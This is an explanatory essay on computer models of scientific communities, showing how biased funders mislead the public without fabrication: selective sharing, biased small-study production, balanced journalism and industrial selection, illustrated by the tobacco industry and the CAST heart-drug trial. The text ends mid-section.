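# Biased funders and selective sharing of results in scientific communities

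## How the models represent a community of scientists

People who decide questions of health, safety or the environment can rarely test scientific claims themselves. They depend on what researchers report, and researchers depend on one another's results. A company with a financial interest in the answer has reason to interfere with both, as the American tobacco industry did on a large scale. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, describe how six tobacco companies agreed in December 1953 to fight science with science, after a study had shown that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The next year the companies set up a committee that promoted research favourable to them and sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

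Some of the science the industry promoted was sound. Philosophers of science use small computer simulations to study how sound findings can leave an audience with a false belief. They can simulate a community of researchers with and without a company and compare what everyone ends up believing. The question also matters for AI companies, which fund and run safety research on their own products and choose which results to publish.

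Most of these simulations start from the same place: a group of honest researchers with no company in sight.

### A doctor with two treatments

A doctor might have an old treatment that is known from long use to cure half of her patients, so prescribing it again teaches her nothing. A new treatment cures either 55% or 45% of patients, but she doesn't know which, and someone has to use it to find out.

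Statisticians call this kind of choice a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler faces two levers that pay out at different rates and can learn about an uncertain lever only by pulling it. The literature labels the old option A and the new one B. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) offers the mnemonic "All Right" for A and "Better" for B, because B is usually the better option in the simulations, though the simulated doctors do not know this.

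Each doctor has a credence, the probability she assigns to the new treatment being better than the old one. Each round she gives all her patients the treatment she expects to cure more of them. The new treatment's cure rate is 0.55 if it is better and 0.45 if it is not, so a doctor with credence c expects it to cure a fraction 0.55c + 0.45(1 − c), or 0.45 + 0.1c, of her patients. This is higher than the old treatment's cure rate of 0.5 only when c is above 0.5. So a doctor with credence 0.51 gives all her patients the new treatment, while one with credence 0.49 gives it to none.

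The models place several such doctors, or scientists testing rival theories, in a network, where linked members see each other's results. In a *complete* network, everyone is linked to everyone else. In a *cycle*, the scientists form a ring and each is linked only to the two next to her. A *wheel* is a cycle in which one member is also linked to everyone else. In each round, every scientist tries her preferred option a fixed number of times, revises her credence based on her own results and those of the scientists linked to her, and chooses again.

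A run can end in two ways. Either every credence falls below 0.5, so everyone returns to the old treatment and no more evidence about the new one arrives, or every credence passes a high threshold, after which a reversal is very unlikely. Weatherall and colleagues set this threshold at 0.99. Bad luck early on can make a community wrongly abandon the new treatment for good, because it stops collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake. A community that wrongly favours the new treatment eventually changes its view, because it keeps using the treatment and collecting evidence against it.

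The economists Bala and Goyal developed the model in *Learning from Neighbors* (1996) to study how people in general learn from those around them, and one of their simulations concerned farmers deciding whether to adopt a new crop. The published version, *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), proves that everyone in a connected society gets the same payoff in the long run, so if the options differ in value, everyone ends up choosing the same one. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman reinterpreted the agents as scientists and the options as rival methods. His 2010 version replaces the single credence with a curve that spreads an agent's belief over every possible success rate between 0 and 1, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor explain in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). The single number is enough for most of what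 follows.

Bala and Goyal simplified their agents to keep the mathematics manageable. An agent picks the option that looks best now and never tries the less promising one just to learn from it. She takes her colleagues' results at face value and infers nothing from their choices, so she does not reason that a colleague who keeps using the new treatment must have seen something encouraging.

### How a result moves a credence

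Bayes' rule fixes how far a result should move her. It is easiest to handle in odds, which divide the credence in a claim by the credence against it. A credence of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 0.25/0.75, or one third. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if the new treatment is better ÷ probability of the data if it is worse)

Suppose a study produces *s* successes and *f* failures. If the true rate is 0.55, the probability of that series of outcomes is 0.55^s × 0.45^f. If the true rate is 0.45, it is 0.45^s × 0.55^f. Divide one by the other and most of it cancels:

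new odds = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^(s − f)

The exponent is the study's net successes, meaning its successes minus its failures. Other pairs of rival rates change only the fraction, which becomes (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε) if the new treatment is better or worse than the old by ε.

A doctor has a credence of 0.25 that the new treatment is better, then reads a study in which it cured 4 of 10 patients. The net successes are 4 − 6 = −2, and (0.55/0.45)⁻² is about 0.67. Multiplying her odds by 0.67 lowers them from 0.333 to 0.223, so her credence falls to 0.223/1.223, or about 0.18. The table gives the same calculation for other results of a ten-patient study, with the chance of each result if the new treatment is better.

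| Cures among 10 patients | Net successes | Credence afterwards, starting from 0.25 | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | 0.09 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 6 | +2 | 0.33 | 24% |
| 8 | +6 | 0.53 | 8% |

A ten-patient study of the better treatment makes it look worse when four or fewer patients are cured, which happens about 26% of the time. Such a result is spurious. The doctors ran the study honestly and reported it accurately, but the better treatment looked worse by chance. This happens less often in larger studies, about 13% of the time with 100 patients and less than 0.1% with 1,000.

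Two features of the formula matter later. First, only the net successes count. A study with 49 cures among 100 patients and a study with 4 cures among 10 both have a net result of −2, so they change the doctor's belief by the same amount. Second, results add up. If she reads of 4 cures in 10 and 6 cures in 10, in either order, the exponents cancel and her belief returns to 0.25. If somebody shows her only the study with 4 cures, her belief stays at 0.18, even though she has made no error in reasoning.

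The formula also implies that a problem is harder when the rival success rates are closer together. If the rates are 0.55 and 0.45, a doubter needs 29 net successes to raise her credence from 0.25 to 0.99. The better treatment produces on average one net success for every ten patients, so she needs the records of roughly 290 people. If the rates are 0.51 and 0.49, each net success multiplies the odds by only 1.04, and the better treatment produces on average only two per hundred patients. The same change in credence then takes 143 net successes and about 7,000 patients, and along the way some individual studies will keep favoring the worse treatment.

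### When it helps to know less

Scientists can do worse when everybody sees every result, as a small example from Zollman shows. Four medical researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better, which it is. The two above 0.5 test it, and both get a mildly discouraging result that has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four hear about both results. Their credences drop to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody ever tests the treatment again. This has a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, chance of happening. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have dropped to about 0.56 and she would have gone on testing.

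His simulations supported this for communities of three to ten scientists. The cycle reached the truth more often than the wheel, and the wheel more often than the complete network, although the complete network was much faster when it succeeded. In a dense network, one unlucky batch of data reaches everyone at once and can lead the whole community to abandon the better option. In a sparse network, the data spreads more slowly, so disagreement lasts longer. Some scientists go on testing the better option, and their later results can win the others back.

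Rosenstock and colleagues named this the Zollman effect and showed that it holds only in a narrow range of settings. Zollman had assumed that the networks would rank the same way at any setting of the model, but he had run it with a better option that succeeded 50.1% of the time against 50% for the other. Rosenstock and colleagues varied these numbers, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. With ten scientists making 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage returned when studies were smaller, because small studies mislead more often, and it shrank in larger communities. Among 100 scientists, even at Zollman's original 50.1%, the complete network found the truth in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds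 on average and the cycle took 1,977.

So the effect is limited to hard problems, where there are few scientists, studies are small, and the options are nearly equal. Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that scientists should share less. They point out that a community could prevent premature consensus without discarding good evidence if some researchers stubbornly kept testing an unpopular option, or if a rule required more data before anyone accepted a theory. The abstract of *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the mechanisms that keep a community diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. A long period of honest disagreement also helps outsiders who want the public to stay unsure.

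### Steering without fraud

The most obvious way for an interested party to exploit such a community is to fabricate results, reporting cures or failures that never happened. Weatherall and colleagues consider fabrication riskier than the alternatives and often less effective. The alternatives require no false data, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) lists closely related methods, including selective publishing and funding selected researchers.

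The terms "selective sharing" and "biased production" come from Weatherall and colleagues, and "industrial selection" comes from Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn 2025) analyses the technique of the same name.

- Selective sharing means publicising only the favourable part of research that others did independently, so the party invents nothing and need not even run a study.
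- Biased production means running one's own sound studies and publishing only the favourable ones; a fabricator makes up data, whereas this party leaves real data in the drawer.
- Industrial selection means funding scientists whose existing methods already favour the funder's conclusion, and these scientists go on reporting exactly what they find.
- Industrial distraction means funding or sharing accurate research that misleads by drawing attention to other causes, remedies or policy effects, so that checking the research for faked data would turn up nothing.

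## Sharing only the favourable results

A company that wants to mislead people without interfering with the research needs an audience that listens to scientists but does no research of its own. Weatherall and colleagues, whose 2018 paper came out in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in December 2020, add such an audience to the network of scientists testing a new treatment. They call its members policy makers, though these could also be voters or patients. Policy makers learn from the scientists' results but influence nobody.

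The simulations also include a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and can reach every policy maker. He wants the policy makers to believe that the old treatment is better, though in the simulations the new one is.

### One round of the model

The scientists start with random credences between 0 and 1. The policy makers start as sceptics, with credences spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.25. Each round, the scientists test treatments and revise their credences as before, and then two more steps follow.

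1. The propagandist picks out every study in which the new treatment failed more often than it succeeded, and sends those studies to all the policy makers.
2. Each policy maker revises her credence by Bayes' rule, using all the results of the scientists she follows and everything the propagandist sent her.

The propagandist never sends a false result and has no effect on the scientists. Like the scientists, the policy maker takes each result at face value, so she does not account for the propagandist having selected it.

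Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They tried communities of 4 to 50 scientists, studies of 1 to 1,000 trials, and success rates for the new treatment of 51% to 70%. They looked at the policy makers' credences when every scientist's credence had passed 0.99. They left out the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer, which made up at most a tenth of the data.

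Without a propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lag slightly behind the scientists' and end up close to the truth. With a propagandist, under many of the model's settings, the policy makers become almost certain that the old treatment is better while the scientists become almost certain that it is worse. The model imitates the tobacco case, where the corresponding false belief would be that smoking is safe.

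### The contest in numbers

Only net successes matter under Bayes' rule, so adding them up shows roughly who will win. Suppose 20 scientists are all testing the new treatment, each on 10 patients a round, and it cures 55% of patients. A policy maker follows 10 of the scientists.

Each ten-patient study adds one net success on average, so the 10 scientists she follows add 10 a round.

The propagandist collects results from all 20 scientists. About 26% of ten-patient studies are spurious, and these average about three more failures than successes. That gives about 0.79 net failures per scientist per round, or 15.8 from all 20.

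So in an average round the policy maker gains 10 and loses 15.8, which leaves 5.8 net failures. Each net failure divides her odds by 1.22, so together they cut her odds to less than a third. Over three average rounds, her credence falls from 0.25 to 0.09, then 0.03, then 0.01.

A policy maker who follows all 20 scientists gains 20 and loses the same 15.8. She would need to follow at least 16 of them for her gain to exceed her loss. When she follows all 20, her credence rises from 0.25 to 0.44, 0.64 and 0.80 over the first three rounds, and it passes 0.99 in the seventh. Without the propagandist, it would pass 0.99 in two rounds.

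These are averages, and individual policy makers fall above or below them by chance. Early in a run, only about half the scientists test the new treatment, which halves both sides of the sum but doesn't change its direction.

Weatherall and colleagues call this contest a tug of war between science and industry. In their appendix, each round multiplies the policy maker's credence by one factor for the scientists, which is always above 1, and another for the propagandist, which is always below 1. Policy makers in the simulations start with an average credence of 0.25, so they suggest reading a final credence below 0.25 as a sign that the propagandist has had more influence than the scientists.

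The sum above counts some studies twice. If a scientist she follows gets a spurious result, the policy maker hears of it from both the scientist and the propagandist, and revises her credence each time. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they ran the simulations without double counting, the results were similar, but the propagandist was less effective, especially against policy makers who followed many scientists.

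In the example, counting each study once reverses the outcome. A policy maker who does this and follows 10 scientists still gains 10 a round, but the propagandist can now add only the spurious results of the other 10, which reduce that gain by 7.9, so the policy maker moves slowly towards the truth. She needs to follow at least 9 of the 20 scientists to avoid moving away from it, compared with 16 for a policy maker who counts twice. If she follows all 20, the propagandist can't show her any results she hasn't already seen.

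Much of the propagandist's strength therefore depends on whether people recognise a study when they meet it again. A regulator with a list of trials probably would, but someone who reads about a study in a newspaper and later in a pamphlet might not. Even if people count each study only once, the propagandist beats anyone who follows eight or fewer of the 20 scientists, and few members of the public follow eight scientists on any question.

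### When the propagandist wins

Policy makers are therefore harder to deceive when they consult more scientists, and this held at every setting in the simulations. Three other features of the research affect how easily they are deceived.

The most obvious factor is how much better the new treatment is than the old one. When it is much better, few studies make it look worse, so the propagandist has little to share. As before, 20 scientists run ten-patient studies, the policy maker follows 10 of them, and repeated studies count twice. If the new treatment cures 60% of patients, each round the policy maker gains 20 net successes from the scientists she follows and loses 9.4 through the studies the propagandist shares. At 70% she gains 40 and loses 2.4. At 51% she gains 2 and loses 22.7, and she would still lose more than she gained if she followed all 20 scientists. Weatherall and colleagues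 expect studies of human subjects to give propagandists plenty of material, because human bodies vary so much.

Study size matters as much. The table shows net successes per round for the same contest at a cure rate of 55%, with larger and smaller studies.

| Patients per study | From the 10 scientists she follows | From the propagandist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −9.0 | −8.0 |
| 5 | +5 | −14.1 | −9.1 |
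| 10 | +10 | −15.8 | −5.8 |
| 20 | +20 | −18.7 | +1.3 |
| 100 | +100 | −16.4 | +83.6 |

The evidence scientists contribute grows in proportion to the size of their studies, but the propagandist contributes about as much with 100 patients per study as with 10. Larger studies give spurious results less often, but those results are further from the truth. The average spurious study has about three more failures than successes with 10 patients and about six more with 100. The lower frequency and the larger error roughly cancel. In the simulations, the propagandist had almost no effect when studies were large enough.

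The closer the treatments are in effectiveness, the larger the studies must be to keep selective sharing from misleading a policy maker. If one treatment cures 50% of patients and the other 55%, studies of about 8 patients are large enough for a policy maker who follows every scientist and counts repeated studies twice. She needs studies of about 190 patients if the better treatment cures 51%, and about 19,000 if it cures 50.1%. A gap one tenth as wide requires studies a hundred times as large.

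Weatherall and colleagues point out in their appendix that, on hard problems, a small increase in study size can help the propagandist. Very small studies often end in a tie, which gives the propagandist nothing to share. If the new treatment cures 51% of patients, a two-patient study goes against it 24% of the time and a ten-patient study 35% of the time. A policy maker who follows all 20 scientists sees, on average, about 9 more failures than successes a round when studies have two patients, and about 19 more when they have ten.

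Weatherall and colleagues found that larger scientific communities often left policy makers worse off, even though more scientists produce more evidence and most of it points the right way. A policy maker has limited time. If she still follows only 10 scientists as the community grows, she hears no more of the good evidence, while the propagandist has more spurious results to choose from. With ten-patient studies and a cure rate of 55%, 10 scientists are enough to protect her in a community of 12, where the propagandist takes away 9.5 net successes a round, but not in a community of 50, where he takes away 39.6. Larger communities were not always worse for policy makers, because the number of scientists also affects how long they take to agree.

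### Why a long debate can help scientists and harm the public

Scientists working on a hard problem can gain from sharing less and taking longer to agree, which is known as the Zollman effect. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews other ways to keep a community diverse, such as having members ignore some colleagues, and concludes that whether the delay is worth it depends on the problem.

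A propagandist can make it harmful for scientists to take longer to agree. Until they agree, some of them keep testing the new treatment and getting spurious results, so each extra round gives the propagandist more of these results to pass on. Whether the delay harms the policy maker depends on whether the propagandist's results outweigh the other evidence the policy maker sees. In the example, a policy maker who follows 10 scientists starts with a confidence of 0.25 in the new treatment, which falls to 0.09 if the scientists agree after one round and to 0.01 if they agree after three. For a policy maker who follows all 20, confidence rises to 0.44 after one round and to 0.80 after three.

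Weatherall and colleagues compared the cycle with the complete network, where scientists reach agreement sooner. When the new treatment worked 70% of the time and each study had 20 trials, policy makers formed more accurate beliefs with the cycle, because they had longer to learn from the scientists. When it worked 55% of the time and each study had 5 trials, their beliefs were more accurate with the complete network, because the propagandist had less time to influence them.

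Scientists benefit from a long disagreement when a problem is hard, but hard problems also give the propagandist the most material. A community that protects its own accuracy by arguing for longer may therefore leave the public with a more mistaken view.

The harm comes from delay combined with propaganda. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake of Uncertain Science* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025) simulated scientists and ordinary citizens with no propagandist. When nobody was biased, closely connected scientists made citizens less likely to favour the correct theory, because misleading results spread widely. So without interference, a slower, less connected scientific community can benefit the public too. But when people gave more weight to evidence from those who shared their views, citizens did best if the scientists had a moderate number of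 connections.

A scientific community could also try to shorten the debate by refusing to publish dissenting results. In *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, Coates modelled how this affects scientists. Hiding dissent usually harmed them, even when one member of the community was deliberately producing biased dissent, but it brought correct agreement sooner. Faster agreement might protect the public from a propagandist who is winning, but the scientists' conclusions would be less reliable.

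### Running studies and publishing some of them

A company can also produce its own evidence, as the tobacco industry did. In Weatherall and colleagues' model of biased production, the propagandist can run a limited number of trials each round. He runs his studies the same way the scientists do but publishes only those in which the new treatment did worse.

Here the propagandist doesn't use the scientists' spurious results, so a larger scientific community gives him no extra material. Weatherall and colleagues found that adding scientists always helped the policy makers. Policy makers also did better when they followed more scientists and when the difference between the treatments was larger. A larger budget helped the propagandist.

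Suppose 10 scientists each run a ten-patient study per round, the new treatment cures 55% of patients, and a policy maker follows half of the scientists. Their studies give her an average of 5 more successes than failures per round. The propagandist also runs ten-patient studies but shares only those with more failures than successes, so each study he runs reduces this surplus by 0.79 on average. He needs seven studies a round to turn her towards the false theory, which means treating 70 patients, while the scientists she follows treat 50.

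The propagandist can do much better by changing the size of his studies. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of one who can afford to test 1,000 patients. He could run one study with all 1,000, or 1,000 studies with one patient each. The table shows what he can expect to publish with each of these study sizes, and with two sizes in between, if the cure rate is 55%.

| Number of studies | Patients in each | Studies he can publish, on average | Net successes he publishes, on average |
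|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 450 | −450 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 | −79 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 | −8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | fewer than 0.001 | almost 0 |

If a biased scientist runs a single large study, it will almost certainly show that the new treatment is better, and he will have to leave it unpublished. If he instead runs 1,000 one-patient studies, about 450 patients will fail to recover. He can publish those 450 studies and hide the 550 successes, so that the new treatment seems never to work. An honest report of all 1,000 patients would have shown about 100 more successes than failures. At that rate, a policy maker would need the full records of about 4,500 patients from honest scientists to offset the 450 published failures.

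A large study reports its successes and failures as one total, so a biased funder can't publish the failures without the successes. With small studies, it can publish the failures separately. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that the funder's best strategy is always to run the smallest studies it can get away with.

Simulations confirmed this with a propagandist who could test 50 patients a round, 10 scientists who each ran ten-patient studies, and policy makers who followed all the scientists. The scientists contributed 10 net successes a round. The propagandist would subtract 22.5 with one-patient studies, about 4 with five ten-patient studies, and about 1 with a single 50-patient study. In the simulations, the policy makers' beliefs became less accurate as his studies became smaller, and a propagandist who ran a few large studies could not mislead anyone.

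### Whether it pays to do the research

Weatherall and colleagues argue that selectively sharing other people's research is often a better strategy than producing biased research, especially when the community is large, the problem is hard or the studies are small. The scientists then produce all the spurious results the funder could want, and he pays only to publicise them. In the example with 20 scientists and ten-patient studies, he gets 15.8 net failures a round this way. To produce as many with ten-patient studies of his own, he would have to treat 200 patients a round, as many as all the scientists together. His own research may also fail to give him the results he wants, and people may ignore it once they learn who paid for it.

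The comparison changes if he can run very small studies, because he needs only about 35 one-patient studies to produce 15.8 net failures. Sharing is the better strategy because research costs money and doctors would hardly trust a company that kept publishing one-patient studies. Those assumptions are reasonable, but the model doesn't include them.

Biased production also works better than selective sharing on a careful audience. If a policy maker follows every scientist and never counts a study twice, selective sharing cannot affect her, because she has already seen every study the propagandist could share. But the studies he produces himself are new to her, and she cannot find the ones he did not publish.

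Both strategies depend on small studies. Weatherall and colleagues compared ways of dividing 100 trials a round among scientists, with a propagandist who ran no trials and only shared the scientists' results. He had few favourable results to share when two scientists ran 50 trials each, and more when ten scientists ran 10 each. Without a propagandist, the policy makers reached the truth however the scientists divided the trials.

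Weatherall and colleagues worry about how universities and journals reward scientists. Researchers advance by publishing often, journals prefer positive findings, and money is short, so it makes sense to run many small studies. Without interference, this does limited damage, because a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can cancel out the spurious ones. But someone who picks out single studies to publicise can use each spurious result.

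They suggest that scientists should get more credit for one large study than for many small ones, even if the large study finds no effect, and that funders should pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. They also suggest that scientists running small studies could combine them before publishing. Ten groups with ten patients each would on average produce between two and three studies that went against the better treatment, while a single study of all 100 patients would go against it about 13% of the time. Combining the studies keeps all ten groups at work and gives the propagandist far less to quote.

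### The journalist who reports both sides

People who do not intend to mislead also choose which results to pass on. University teachers choose which studies to discuss, and review writers choose which to include. Many scientists do not publish studies that found nothing, which biases the record before anyone else sees it. Weatherall and colleagues examine journalists in more detail because, from 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission required American broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way, which in practice meant roughly equal time for each side. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule, the Fairness Doctrine, to insist that broadcasters cover research favourable to it.

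In this version of the model, a journalist replaces the propagandist, and policy makers get all their information from the journalist. Each round, the journalist randomly picks one result that favours the new treatment and one that favours the old. If no study in a round supports one side, the journalist repeats that side's result from the round before. Weatherall and colleagues compared this journalist with one who reports two results chosen at random and one who reports everything.

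Balanced reporting never gave policy makers more accurate beliefs than the alternatives did, and for many settings it gave them much less accurate ones. But whenever the scientists moved towards the truth, the policy makers did too, though more slowly.

Studies that favour the better treatment tend to do so by a wider margin than studies that go against it. With ten-patient studies and a cure rate of 55%, the average favourable study has about 3.55 more successes than failures, and the average unfavourable one has about 3.03 more failures than successes. A journalist who reports one of each therefore gives policy makers about 0.5 more successes than failures per round. Two random studies would give them 2 more on average, and reporting every study from 20 scientists would give them 20 more. A policy maker whose credence that the treatment is better starts at 0.25 reaches 0.99 in 2 rounds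 if she hears every result, in about 15 if she hears two random ones, and in about 54 if she hears one of each.

In real debates, 54 rounds could mean years in which scientists agree but the public doesn't. That may be enough for an interested party that only wants to delay regulation. A journalist who gives balanced coverage has the same effect as a propagandist who is losing but still slows policy makers down.

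Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist who reported only surprising results. This led policy makers to the wrong theory under some model settings, but the outcome depended so much on the size of the studies that the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

Balanced reporting does more lasting harm when readers want to know how large something is than when they only want to know which of two theories is right. Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, modelled readers who estimate the average of a series of events, such as the severity of hurricane seasons. Society regards some value as normal, and this neutral point may be out of date. Before reporting a season above the neutral point, a balanced journalist waits for one below it, then reports the two together.

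Suppose that the severity of seasons varies around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and that people still regard 0 as normal. About 84% of seasons are then worse than normal, but only half of the reported seasons are. The worse seasons average 1.29 and the milder ones −0.53, so the reported average is 0.38. A reader who takes the reports at face value will settle on about that figure, and more reports of the same kind will not correct her estimate. The policy makers in the earlier model recovered because they were choosing between only two possible cure rates, so even a slight surplus of evidence for the right one was eventually enough.

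Balanced reporting helps when journalists exaggerate or report only extreme events, as they often do. Both habits push readers' estimates too far from the neutral point, and pairing each report with one from the other side pulls the estimates back. Across all the settings that Mohseni and colleagues tried, balanced reporting was associated with smaller errors on average, but it did not improve readers' estimates when journalists neither exaggerated nor reported only extreme events.

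The benefit disappeared when readers had confirmation bias, which Mohseni and colleagues modelled as a tendency to ignore reports far from what the reader already believes. Balanced reporting gave these readers two clusters of reports, one on each side of the neutral point. They accepted the cluster nearer to their own view and ignored the other, so people who read the same news could end up further apart.

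Mohseni and colleagues expect that if a news outlet reported only the events on one side of the neutral point, as a propagandist would, requiring it to report both sides would probably improve its readers' beliefs. They did not model this case.

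## Funding honest scientists whose methods favour a conclusion

Selective sharing and biased production both depend on results that the audience never sees, so a reader who found every study could correct for the bias. Industrial selection involves no hidden results, because the company-funded scientists publish everything they find. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, drew the idea from a medical disaster of the 1980s, in which doctors gave heart patients drugs that made them more likely to die.

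### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Many people who survive a heart attack have occasional extra heartbeats, and doctors knew that these patients died suddenly more often than others. In 1978 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that the extra beats help to cause cardiac arrest, so suppressing them might prevent it. But he warned that the available drugs could make the heartbeat worse and that most people with extra beats needed no treatment. Holman (2015), in *The Fundamental Antagonism*, explains that Lown sorted patients into five grades and favoured treating only the two most severe. Lown's group also judged drugs by whether patients stayed alive.

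Two other cardiologists, Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed the extra beats. Suppression is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. It shows up within days or weeks, while a survival study takes years and costs far more.

Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When the manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive", another argued against using Lown's grades in research, and Morganroth explained how to analyse data on suppression. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present.

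Winkle later found that the drugs could have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Suppression gradually became the usual measure of success, even among researchers with no industry money. Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his mind.

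The companies had a lot to gain from his approach. According to Holman, Lown's restrictions would have excluded nearly 85% of the patients manufacturers hoped to sell the drugs to. Early studies had found that in roughly 11% of patients the drugs could cause a cardiac arrest that was unusually hard to reverse.

In 1987 the US government began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether the drugs saved lives. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave each patient a drug, then compared the drugs with a placebo only in patients whose extra beats had been suppressed. By Morganroth's measure, the drugs had already succeeded in everyone the trial compared. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after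 ten months on average, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* gives a later count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo.

CAST did not establish how the drugs affect every kind of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, objects that doctors have extended the result to heart conditions the trial did not study.

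Estimates of how many people the drugs killed vary widely. Holman and Bruner, relying on Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, write of tens if not hundreds of thousands of deaths. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared sales of the drugs with American death rates from coronary disease and found no rise in deaths as sales grew. They concluded that the data ruled out 6,000 or more extra deaths a year. Anderson and Pratt had both studied drugs of this kind in the 1980s, so they had a stake in the result. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that the chairman of a congressional hearing cited an informal survey of cardiologists that put the toll at up to 3,000 among patients with milder conditions. Spread over the two or three years before CAST, that is about one death a year for every 200,000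 Americans, too few to show in national figures. Anderson and Pratt's finding is therefore compatible with the survey's estimate but not with Moore's.

The companies also did more than select scientists. Bristol-Myers, which made encainide, promoted it for milder cases while FDA officials complained that its brochure was unbalanced. The FDA had weakened its position by approving the drug for those cases. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, summarises further tactics from Holman's account. Companies published the same study several times, in some cases hindered the publication of contrary evidence, and gave cardiologists early experience of the drugs through marketing trials. Morganroth also used his position as chair to prevent critical discussion. Because so many causes were at work, we can't tell from this history how much damage selection does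 by itself. We also can't rule out that the money influenced the researchers without their noticing.

### A community of incorruptible scientists

Holman and Bruner used a simulation to isolate the effect of selection. They started from Zollman's network of scientists. In their version, the two options are a heart drug and no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without treatment and 45% of the time with the drug. They changed Zollman's model in three ways.

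1. Scientists differ in productivity. Each runs between 50 and 100 trials a round, and every number in that range is equally likely.
2. Scientists differ in method. Each has her own success rate for the drug, which the computer draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0.45, and her own rate for no treatment, from one centred on 0.5. Both curves have the same spread. The gap between her rate and the true one is her methodological bias.
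3. Scientists come and go. In each round there is a 2% chance that one of them leaves. A newcomer takes the place, with random beliefs and random productivity, but copies the method of a scientist already there. The chance of copying a particular scientist equals her share of all the trials that the remaining scientists run.

Methods can be biased even when the scientists using them are honest and competent. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, give an example from chemistry. A group of chemists reported that a reaction worked in the presence of an iron salt, but other groups could not repeat it. The original group's reagent contained undetected traces of metal that turned out to be crucial to the reaction.

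In Holman and Bruner's simulations, the funder pays every scientist whose personal success rate for the drug is above 0.48, which is 0.03 higher than the true rate. The payment lets her run extra trials each round but does not affect her beliefs or method. Holman and Bruner simulated communities of 20 scientists with 0, 20 or 100 extra trials.

Even without a funder, communities reached the truth less often as their methods became more varied, and at moderate levels of variety many runs ended with everyone using the drug. Funding made this worse, especially when payments were larger. When all the scientists used the same method, the funder could do nothing, because nobody's results were above the threshold. The general pattern held in both dense and sparse networks.

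### How a small subsidy spreads a method

Suppose the spread of methods, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.05. The funder's threshold of 0.48 is then 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and about 27% of scientists qualify. If everyone runs 75 trials a round to begin with, those scientists produce 27% of all trials and train 27% of newcomers. With 100 extra trials each, they produce 175 trials a round while the others still produce 75. The calculation is

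(0.27 × 175) ÷ (0.27 × 175 + 0.73 × 75) ≈ 0.47

so they now produce about 47% of all trials and train about 47% of newcomers. Most of these newcomers have inherited a method that qualifies for funding, so they get the subsidy too. Once scientists with such methods hold 47% of the posts, they train about 67% of the next newcomers.

At first, the extra trials matter less than the training. The drug's average success rate is about 0.51 with the funded scientists' methods and about 0.43 with the others' methods. If everybody tested the drug in the first round, the subsidy would raise the average result from 0.45 to about 0.47. That is still below the 0.5 for no treatment, so a reader of the whole literature would, on average, still reach the right answer. The risk of a wrong answer grows as scientists retire and the proportions of the two groups change.

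If turnover in the model continues for long enough, everyone's method descends from a single scientist's. A rough calculation from the model's rules gives about a 24% chance that this method makes the drug look better than no treatment when there is no funder. The chance rises to about 43% if each funded scientist gets 20 extra trials, and to about 55% with 100. More trials don't raise it much further, because the funder considers only how good a scientist's method makes the drug look, and about 43% of the scientists it pays use methods that make going untreated look even better. A company that compared how each method makes the drug and no treatment look would waste less money.

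This also explains why varied methods cause trouble with no company involved. The table shows how many scientists have misleading methods at different spreads.

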